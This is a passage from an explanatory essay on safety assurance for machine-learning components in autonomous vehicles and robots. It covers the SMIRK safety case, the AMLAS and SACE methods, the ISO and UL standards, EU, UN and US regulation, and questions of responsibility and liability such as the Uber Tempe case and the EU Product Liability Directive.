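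Principle 4 concerns hazards that the design creates. Once SMIRK's second network rejects an object as unfamiliar, the system ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. It follows from this rule that SMIRK will never brake for a pedestrian it has wrongly rejected, but no one can tell by inspecting the network which pedestrians it will reject.

The last principle, 4+1, ties the confidence required to the risk. Standards usually do this with tables that prescribe stricter development methods for higher integrity levels. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, object that these standards never state how much each method reduces software failures, so nobody can say which methods for machine learning would be equally effective. The most demanding level allows a safety function to fail at most about once in 10,000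 demands, while common image classifiers get between one in ten and one in 1,000 images wrong. The difference is large, although one wrong frame does not amount to a failed function, because a car processes many frames. If a carmaker removes the driver and a detector's requirement rises from ASIL B to ASIL D, its engineers cannot look up in any table how many more training images they need.

### AMLAS for the learned component

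AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is the University of York method that SMIRK's developers followed. Each of its six stages supplies part of the safety case, along with an argument pattern whose blanks the developers fill in. For the stop-sign detector, the stages work like this:

1. Scoping: Engineers work out what the rest of the car needs from the detector. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and estimate how many signs the car will meet.
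2. Requirements: They translate this into something developers can measure, such as a minimum average precision of 0.90, and list the conditions in which it must hold.
3. Data: They collect images that are relevant, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete enough to cover the listed conditions.
4. Learning: Developers train many candidate models, record the reasons for their decisions, and choose a model by weighing missed signs against false detections.
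5. Verification: People who did not develop the model test it on images its developers have never used, and deliberately include hard ones, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light.
6. Deployment: Engineers install the model, test the whole system and check that it can tolerate the errors they expect.

For the third stage, Paterson and colleagues list four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data should include every one that can occur. At 100 images per combination, a single type of sign could need more than 170,000 images. In the example, the data has too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. The safety case then also depends on how realistic the synthetic rain is.

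AMLAS is designed mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with generative models such as large language models, so the method doesn't yet fit a driving model like Alpamayo well. AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk as an input.

### One branch, from claim to evidence

One branch of SMIRK's published safety case concerns missed pedestrians:

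| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements on the roads SMIRK is designed for | The claims below, assuming that the requirements are the right ones |
| It identifies pedestrians when a collision is less than four seconds away | Numerical limits on its errors |
| It misses no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres | Tests by engineers who did not develop it |
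| In those tests it missed 3.2 percent | 2,927 misses in 92,592 images |
| The test images are good enough to stand for the pedestrians it will meet | A written justification of how the testers chose them |

The published results show a weakness in the second network that isn't apparent from the 3.2 percent alone. The detector by itself missed a pedestrian in only 165 of those images. Nearly all the other misses occurred because the second network rejected real pedestrians as unfamiliar. The independent testers used three simulated pedestrians: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Across all distances, adding the second network raised the number of misses from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the road worker.

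Each pedestrian figure went through the same 616 scripted scenarios, so about a third of the close-range images should show the road worker. That would mean SMIRK missed him in about 9 percent of his images within 50 metres, above the 7 percent limit. His work clothes probably looked unlike anything in the training data. Borg and colleagues name children as the most troublesome group and conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, including identifying pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The average miss rate is within the limit, but the road worker's estimated rate does not support their conclusion about appearance.

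Tests of the complete system didn't expose the problem either. SMIRK began braking in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, but only four of them featured the road worker. SMIRK only had to start braking to pass, so two of the 25 passes ended in collisions. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit her at almost its full speed of 58 kilometres an hour.

When the second network rejects an object, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver, which its safety case treats as acceptable. In a driverless car, the same response would leave nobody to brake for the road worker.

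A careful reader can find these problems in the published tables, but for a real car nobody could check the last claim in the branch, that the test images are good enough. SMIRK's developers can check it because their simulator's catalogue has only eight human figures. A real car will meet people in clothes, postures and weather that no catalogue lists. Engineers can photograph more streets, study accident statistics and add difficult cases, but they have no complete list to compare the images with. The claim therefore remains a judgement, and every error rate measured on those images depends on it.

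### SACE for the whole machine

A car with an excellent detector can still make a bad decision. York's companion method, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, covers the complete machine. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in July.

SACE has eight stages. Engineers define where the machine will operate and what it will do (stage 1), and identify scenarios in which its decisions could cause harm (stage 2). They then write a "safe operating concept" (stage 3), which sets out how the machine will stay safe, for example by slowing down in heavy rain or giving way to ambulances. They derive safety requirements from this concept (stage 4) and check that the design preserves them (stage 5). They also work upwards from possible failures, such as a missed pedestrian, to their effects on the whole machine (stage 6).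 Stage 7 covers what happens outside the intended conditions, and stage 8 is verification. Engineers use AMLAS for the part of the safety argument about any learned component.

Stage 7 matters most for a machine without a driver. A car with driver assistance can hand control to its driver when it starts to snow. McDermid and colleagues point out that this handover may not be feasible or ethical for an autonomous machine, so its designers have to plan how it will stay safe by itself. The Cruise crash shows how hard this is, because pulling over was part of such a plan.

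SACE requires an agreed definition of "sufficiently safe" but does not provide one. It stops at deployment and leaves managing safety during operation to other methods. An update to cars already in service introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, and its trouble in the San Francisco power cut came partly from how the company staffed its fleet. Even with a thorough SACE case for the original car, Waymo would have needed to continue safety work after deployment to catch either problem.

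According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies*, organisations in several industries use AMLAS and SACE, and regulators recommend them. The centre developed both methods, and their adoption is not evidence that they prevent accidents.

### What the newer standards add

ISO 26262 covers faults, but a detector can miss a road worker without any part being broken. That danger falls under ISO 21448, published in 2022. Developers following it test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones, for example by driving in varied conditions. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

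ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It gives guidance on writing safety requirements for a learned component, managing its data, arguing that it is safe and monitoring it after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less agreement to publish than a full ISO standard.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address, such as perception errors and misuse by people. It doesn't set a passing score for driving or prescribe a particular technology, but it does require an independent assessment. A company can therefore conform to UL 4600 with an inscrutable model if it can defend its argument that the product is safe.

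The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which compare the argument with what happens in the field. Each indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a car takes more than half a second to detect a clearly visible pedestrian in at most one in 10 million encounters. The logs from the first million encounters contain three such delays. Even at the maximum rate claimed, the expected number would be 0.1, and the probability of three or more would be about 1 in 6,500. The company should therefore reject the claim and find out which other parts of the safety case depended on it.

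This is faster than waiting for injuries, but it works only for errors that leave a trace. A log can show that the car detected a pedestrian late, but if the car never detected her, the log may show an empty road. To find missed detections, companies need another source of information, such as a second type of sensor or people who review samples of the video.

### The National Academies report

The National Academies concluded in their 2025 report that machine learning brings enough uncertainty to require new approaches. They expect engineers to begin with existing risk-management techniques but warn that these may fall short. They list safety cases among the techniques for verifying a system, along with software testing and model-based checks. They also propose a research agenda to bring machine learning and safety engineering together.

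Two examples in the National Academies report show why machine learning and safety engineering are hard to reconcile. Deep learning cut the error rate on a well-known image-recognition test from 26 percent to less than 3 percent. That was a triumph for machine learning, but a safety engineer would still see a component that might be wrong about once in every 33 pictures. In the second example, a drone that learned to race by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the course, human champions easily beat the learned drones. A racing team can accept that result and retrain, but a robotaxi company may discover a similar weakness when its car encounters an altered road.

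### What the law requires

The EU's present Machinery Directive dates from 2006. Adler and Klaes note that it requires makers to prevent software faults from creating hazards, but that the standards supporting it were written for conventional programs. Under the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, an independent body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Makers can't certify these functions themselves, as they can most machines.

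The Regulation also requires such a machine to stay within its defined task and movement space. It must record data about its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning during operation, but it is less clear whether it covers a network whose parameters are fixed after training. This matters for factory robots because most learned person detectors would be fixed networks. A fixed network is easier to test but no easier to interpret, so inscrutability gives no reason to exempt it.

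The EU's AI Act classes an AI safety component as high-risk if the product it belongs to needs an independent assessment under certain EU product laws. Its makers must have a risk-management system, technical documentation, automatic logs, and evidence of accuracy and robustness. Users must be able to interpret the output, and people must be able to oversee the system effectively. These rules were originally due to apply to products from 2 August 2027. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028, and to set AI requirements for machinery through the Machinery Regulation. The Act's requirements also don't apply directly to cars, but the EU must take them into account in its vehicle rules.

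Many countries apply UN regulations to cars, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, combines physical tests with an audit of the maker's safety documentation, and requires a driver who can take over. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those without a driver. It calls for a safety case, an audited safety-management system, tests, and monitoring once the cars are in use. It binds only countries that choose to apply it.

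The United States has no such approval. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, but no federal standard specifies how well automated driving software must drive. A company whose vehicle cannot meet an equipment standard, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls. Federal regulators therefore act mostly after the cars are on the road, as they did with Waymo and the school buses.

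| Rule | Understanding of the model | Test results | Human oversight | Documented argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Not required | Part of the assessment | People must be able to correct the machine | Risk assessment and technical file |
| EU AI Act | Enough to interpret its output | Accuracy and robustness | Required | Risk management and technical documentation |
| UN Regulation 157 | Not required | Required | A driver must be available | Audited safety documentation |
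| UN automated driving regulation | Not required | Required | Depends on the system | Safety case |
| US federal rules | Not required | None for driving software | Not required | Not required |

None of these rules requires anyone to predict a model's behaviour from its inner workings. The AI Act comes closest by requiring that users be able to interpret a system's output, but a user can understand that a box marks a pedestrian without knowing when the system will fail to detect one. The Act also requires human oversight, which is hard to apply to sudden dangers because the supervisor has no time to act.

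### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Most of these rules rely on documents, so their value depends largely on how honestly people write and read them. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the danger that destroyed it.

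Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages this mistake through confirmation bias, because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this among several published criticisms. Others are that engineers get little guidance on constructing a good argument, that safety cases express uncertainty poorly, and that their value depends on the regulatory culture.

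Learned components make the problem worse because a reviewer who doubts a claim about a detector usually has to rely on tests the developer designed, using data the developer chose.

One response is independent review of the safety case, which UL 4600 requires. This helps only if the reviewers have the time, skill and authority to disagree. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had approved work without checking it properly. SMIRK's independent testers produced the figures that show the problem with the road worker, but the conclusions drawn from them don't mention it.

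Another reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the method. In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, reviewers write down specific reasons why a claim might be false, known as defeaters. The team making the safety case must then answer each defeater with evidence, change the system, or openly accept the remaining doubt. A reviewer of SMIRK might have written that the second network rejects some kinds of pedestrian far more often than others. The developers could have tested that in minutes with data they already had.

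Someone still has to think of each defeater, and for a learned detector, reviewers must draw on past failures, knowledge of the road and imagination. Publishing the safety case lets more people look for weaknesses, but few companies publish theirs in anything like SMIRK's detail. Field data can reveal problems that no reviewer thought of, if the company chose its indicators before it knew the results and is willing to take its machines out of service when a claim fails.

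## Who is responsible for harm

Even a machine with an honest safety case may eventually hurt someone, because a tolerable risk is not zero. People then ask who is to blame and who should pay, and the answers can differ. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) notes that criminal law mostly follows moral fault, while civil law can make people pay for harm that was not their fault.

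### Control and knowledge

Two conditions for blame go back to Aristotle. As Burton and colleagues state them, a person must have had enough control over an action for it to reflect what she intended, and must have understood the action and its likely consequences. A driver who has an unforeseeable seizure at the wheel lacks control, and a nurse who gives the wrong drug because someone swapped the labels lacks knowledge. Ignorance is no excuse if it comes from carelessness, so a nurse who gives the wrong drug because she never reads labels is still to blame.

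Autonomy weakens the first condition, control, and inscrutability weakens the second, knowledge. Blame requires both, but as with assurance, people can often make up for the loss of one. The engineers of a driverless train controlled its behaviour in advance by writing its rules, and a radiologist can check a model's reading herself. Nobody can do either with a driverless car that relies on learned perception, so it is harder to blame anyone.

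### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
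3. A machine that learns during operation has no such fixed behaviour. Its surroundings shape what it does, its maker cannot read what its network has stored, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has better information than a person, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

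He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible. One of his examples is a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

The third premise fits some machines better than others. A robotaxi's network normally stays fixed between updates, so its developers know much more about it than a manufacturer knows about a robot that changes its own behaviour in a customer's home.

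### Blame for taking a risk

One reply is that developers choose to deploy a machine they cannot fully predict. The maker of the lifting robots described earlier would know that a large fleet might drop dozens of people a year, though not which people. Matthias sets the standard too high when he dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee against errors. A driver who sets off with worn-out brakes is to blame for the crash even if he could not have predicted where it would happen.

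Developers can know about and control a risk without being able to foresee or prevent a particular injury. How much blame they deserve depends on whether the risk was reasonable. If a company tested its care robot thoroughly, told buyers the failure rate and sold a machine that drops fewer people than human carers do, perhaps nobody deserves blame the next time it drops someone. Blameless accidents are not new, but when the system is inscrutable, the company may also be unable to tell the family why the accident happened.

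Responsibility can also be shared. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because of a tracking failure, a map error and a rule about pulling over, and different people probably worked on each. Perhaps none of them knew enough to foresee the result, but the company could have combined what they knew. But when many people each contribute a little, it is hard to find enough fault in any one of them, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

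Companies can also accept responsibility in advance. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Such a promise gives an injured person someone to turn to, although accepting liability for a crash is different from deserving blame for it. Burton and colleagues want developers to take on more responsibility during design, by having engineers, lawyers and experienced drivers agree on what a car should do in borderline cases, such as whether to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. The car's behaviour would then reflect somebody's considered intention. Burton and colleagues accept that this does not cover what happens to the system after design.

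Finally, victims can be compensated without anyone being blamed. Matthias himself observes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes. Insurance settles who pays, but it can reduce the incentive to be careful unless insurers charge more for dangerous machines.

### The liability gap

Burton and colleagues describe a separate liability gap, in which the injured person bears the cost. Suppose a care agency sends a carer who negligently drops a woman while lifting her. Under English law, the woman can sue the carer. She can also sue the agency without proving that it did anything wrong itself, because an employer is legally responsible for its employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability).

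If the agency sends a robot and it drops the woman in the same way, she cannot make this claim. A robot is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a civil wrong for which the agency could be vicariously liable. She would have to show that the agency itself was careless, for instance in choosing or maintaining the robot, and an agency that followed the manufacturer's instructions will rarely have been careless. She could sue the manufacturer, but she would have to prove either negligence or a defect, and both are difficult to prove when nobody can understand how the machine makes its decisions.

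The gap also creates a bad incentive, because an agency could reduce its legal costs by replacing carers with robots even if the robots dropped more people. Burton and colleagues propose a law that would treat the robot as if it were an employee, solely to make its user liable. This would work well for an agency, which can insure itself and choose between robots and carers. But a daughter who buys a robot for her mother might have to pay for a failure she could neither foresee nor prevent.

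### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. There the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find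 the software error before the public heard of it. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

### The prosecution of the Uber operator

In Tempe, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian its software had failed to recognise. Within days the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety operator might face charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons in her one-page letter, but she recommended expert analysis of what the operator should have been able to see.

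The local prosecutor's office charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

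Elish's concept fits this case only in part, because the operator had real control. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. Nothing blocked the operator's view, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had false information. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She also knew the danger, since her training covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks and Uber's rules banned phones.

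Uber also had control and knowledge. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. In the middle of that period, it removed the second operator from its cars. The company therefore had direct evidence that its operators were not always watching.

In the Tempe crash, both the operator and the company met the classical conditions for blame, so there was no responsibility gap. Prosecutors charged only the operator, though she was not an innocent scapegoat. Some facts remain in dispute. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work phone with a messaging program that Uber's staff used, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that is true, Uber's share of the blame is larger. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, so compensation did not have to wait for these facts to be resolved.

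### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. Under its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government can authorise such a car only if it is satisfied that the car can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. The benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison.

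Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, with general responsibility for keeping the car's driving safe and legal. If the car breaks a traffic law, the government can fine the company and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the journey.

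A person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. She remains responsible for other things, such as insurance. The immunity ends if the car asks her to take over and she has not done so by the end of the notice period. The notice must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must cope safely if she doesn't respond. A crumple zone could still form at the handover, because people vary so much in how quickly they take over.

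A 2018 Act makes the car's insurer compensate the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever else is liable. Burton and colleagues call this an ad hoc solution because it covers only vehicles.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. Permits for driverless passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). But the government cannot authorise any car as self-driving until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft statement ran until 9 September. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* aims to put the Act into effect in 2027.

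London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, began on 3 September 2026 with a licensed driver at the wheel. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes it as a one-year trial of up to 15 cars. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars operate under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver, and that the new permits remained unused. Because the new immunity covers only authorised cars, these drivers are legally in much the same position as Uber's operator in Tempe.

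### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products of nearly every kind, including robots. It applies to those that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The new directive removes several obstacles that Burton and colleagues found in Britain's version of the old rules:

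| Obstacle under the old rules | New directive |
|---|---|
| Software may not count as a product unless it comes on a physical medium | Software counts as a product, however the company supplies it |
| The manufacturer is not liable for defects that arise after sale | It stays liable if the defect comes from updates or learning within its control |
| The victim must prove a defect in a machine that nobody can read | Courts can presume the defect, the causal link or both |
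| The manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | This defence remains, but member states may remove it in some circumstances |

The presumption applies if the victim faces excessive difficulty in proving the case, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect or a causal link is at least likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and says that a victim need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.

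The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it may be no better able than the victim to interpret its model. The directive thus shifts much of the burden of inscrutability from the injured person to the manufacturer, which can reduce it somewhat by keeping better logs or using a simpler design.

### A care robot at home

Suppose a robot drops a woman between her bed and her wheelchair, and she breaks a hip. If the new directive applies, she can claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless or explaining what went wrong inside the network. The manufacturer normally owes just as much for a defect even if her daughter was supposed to be watching and had left the room. This matters because a manual might tell families to supervise every lift, even though nobody could react to a fall that takes a third of a second.

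The woman still has to show that a defect is likely. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody has established what people may expect of a lifting robot. If it drops one person in every 10,000 lifts, a court could treat each fall as a defect or as the known limit of a useful machine. The presumption makes facts easier to prove but doesn't set the standard for safety. Approval rules might help set it, but they do not yet specify an acceptable error rate for a learned model.

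The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. If a robot carries away a woman's cane and she spends a frightening afternoon unable to leave her chair, she may have no claim under it.

The directive also does not make the care agency liable for the robot as it would be for an employee. In Britain, where the directive does not apply, a client would have no such claim against the agency and would also face the older obstacles to suing the manufacturer. Care robots have no equivalent of the authorised self-driving entity, and no general rule requires an insurer to pay the victim first. Many household robots come from young companies, so a person with a strong claim could find that the manufacturer has gone out of business.
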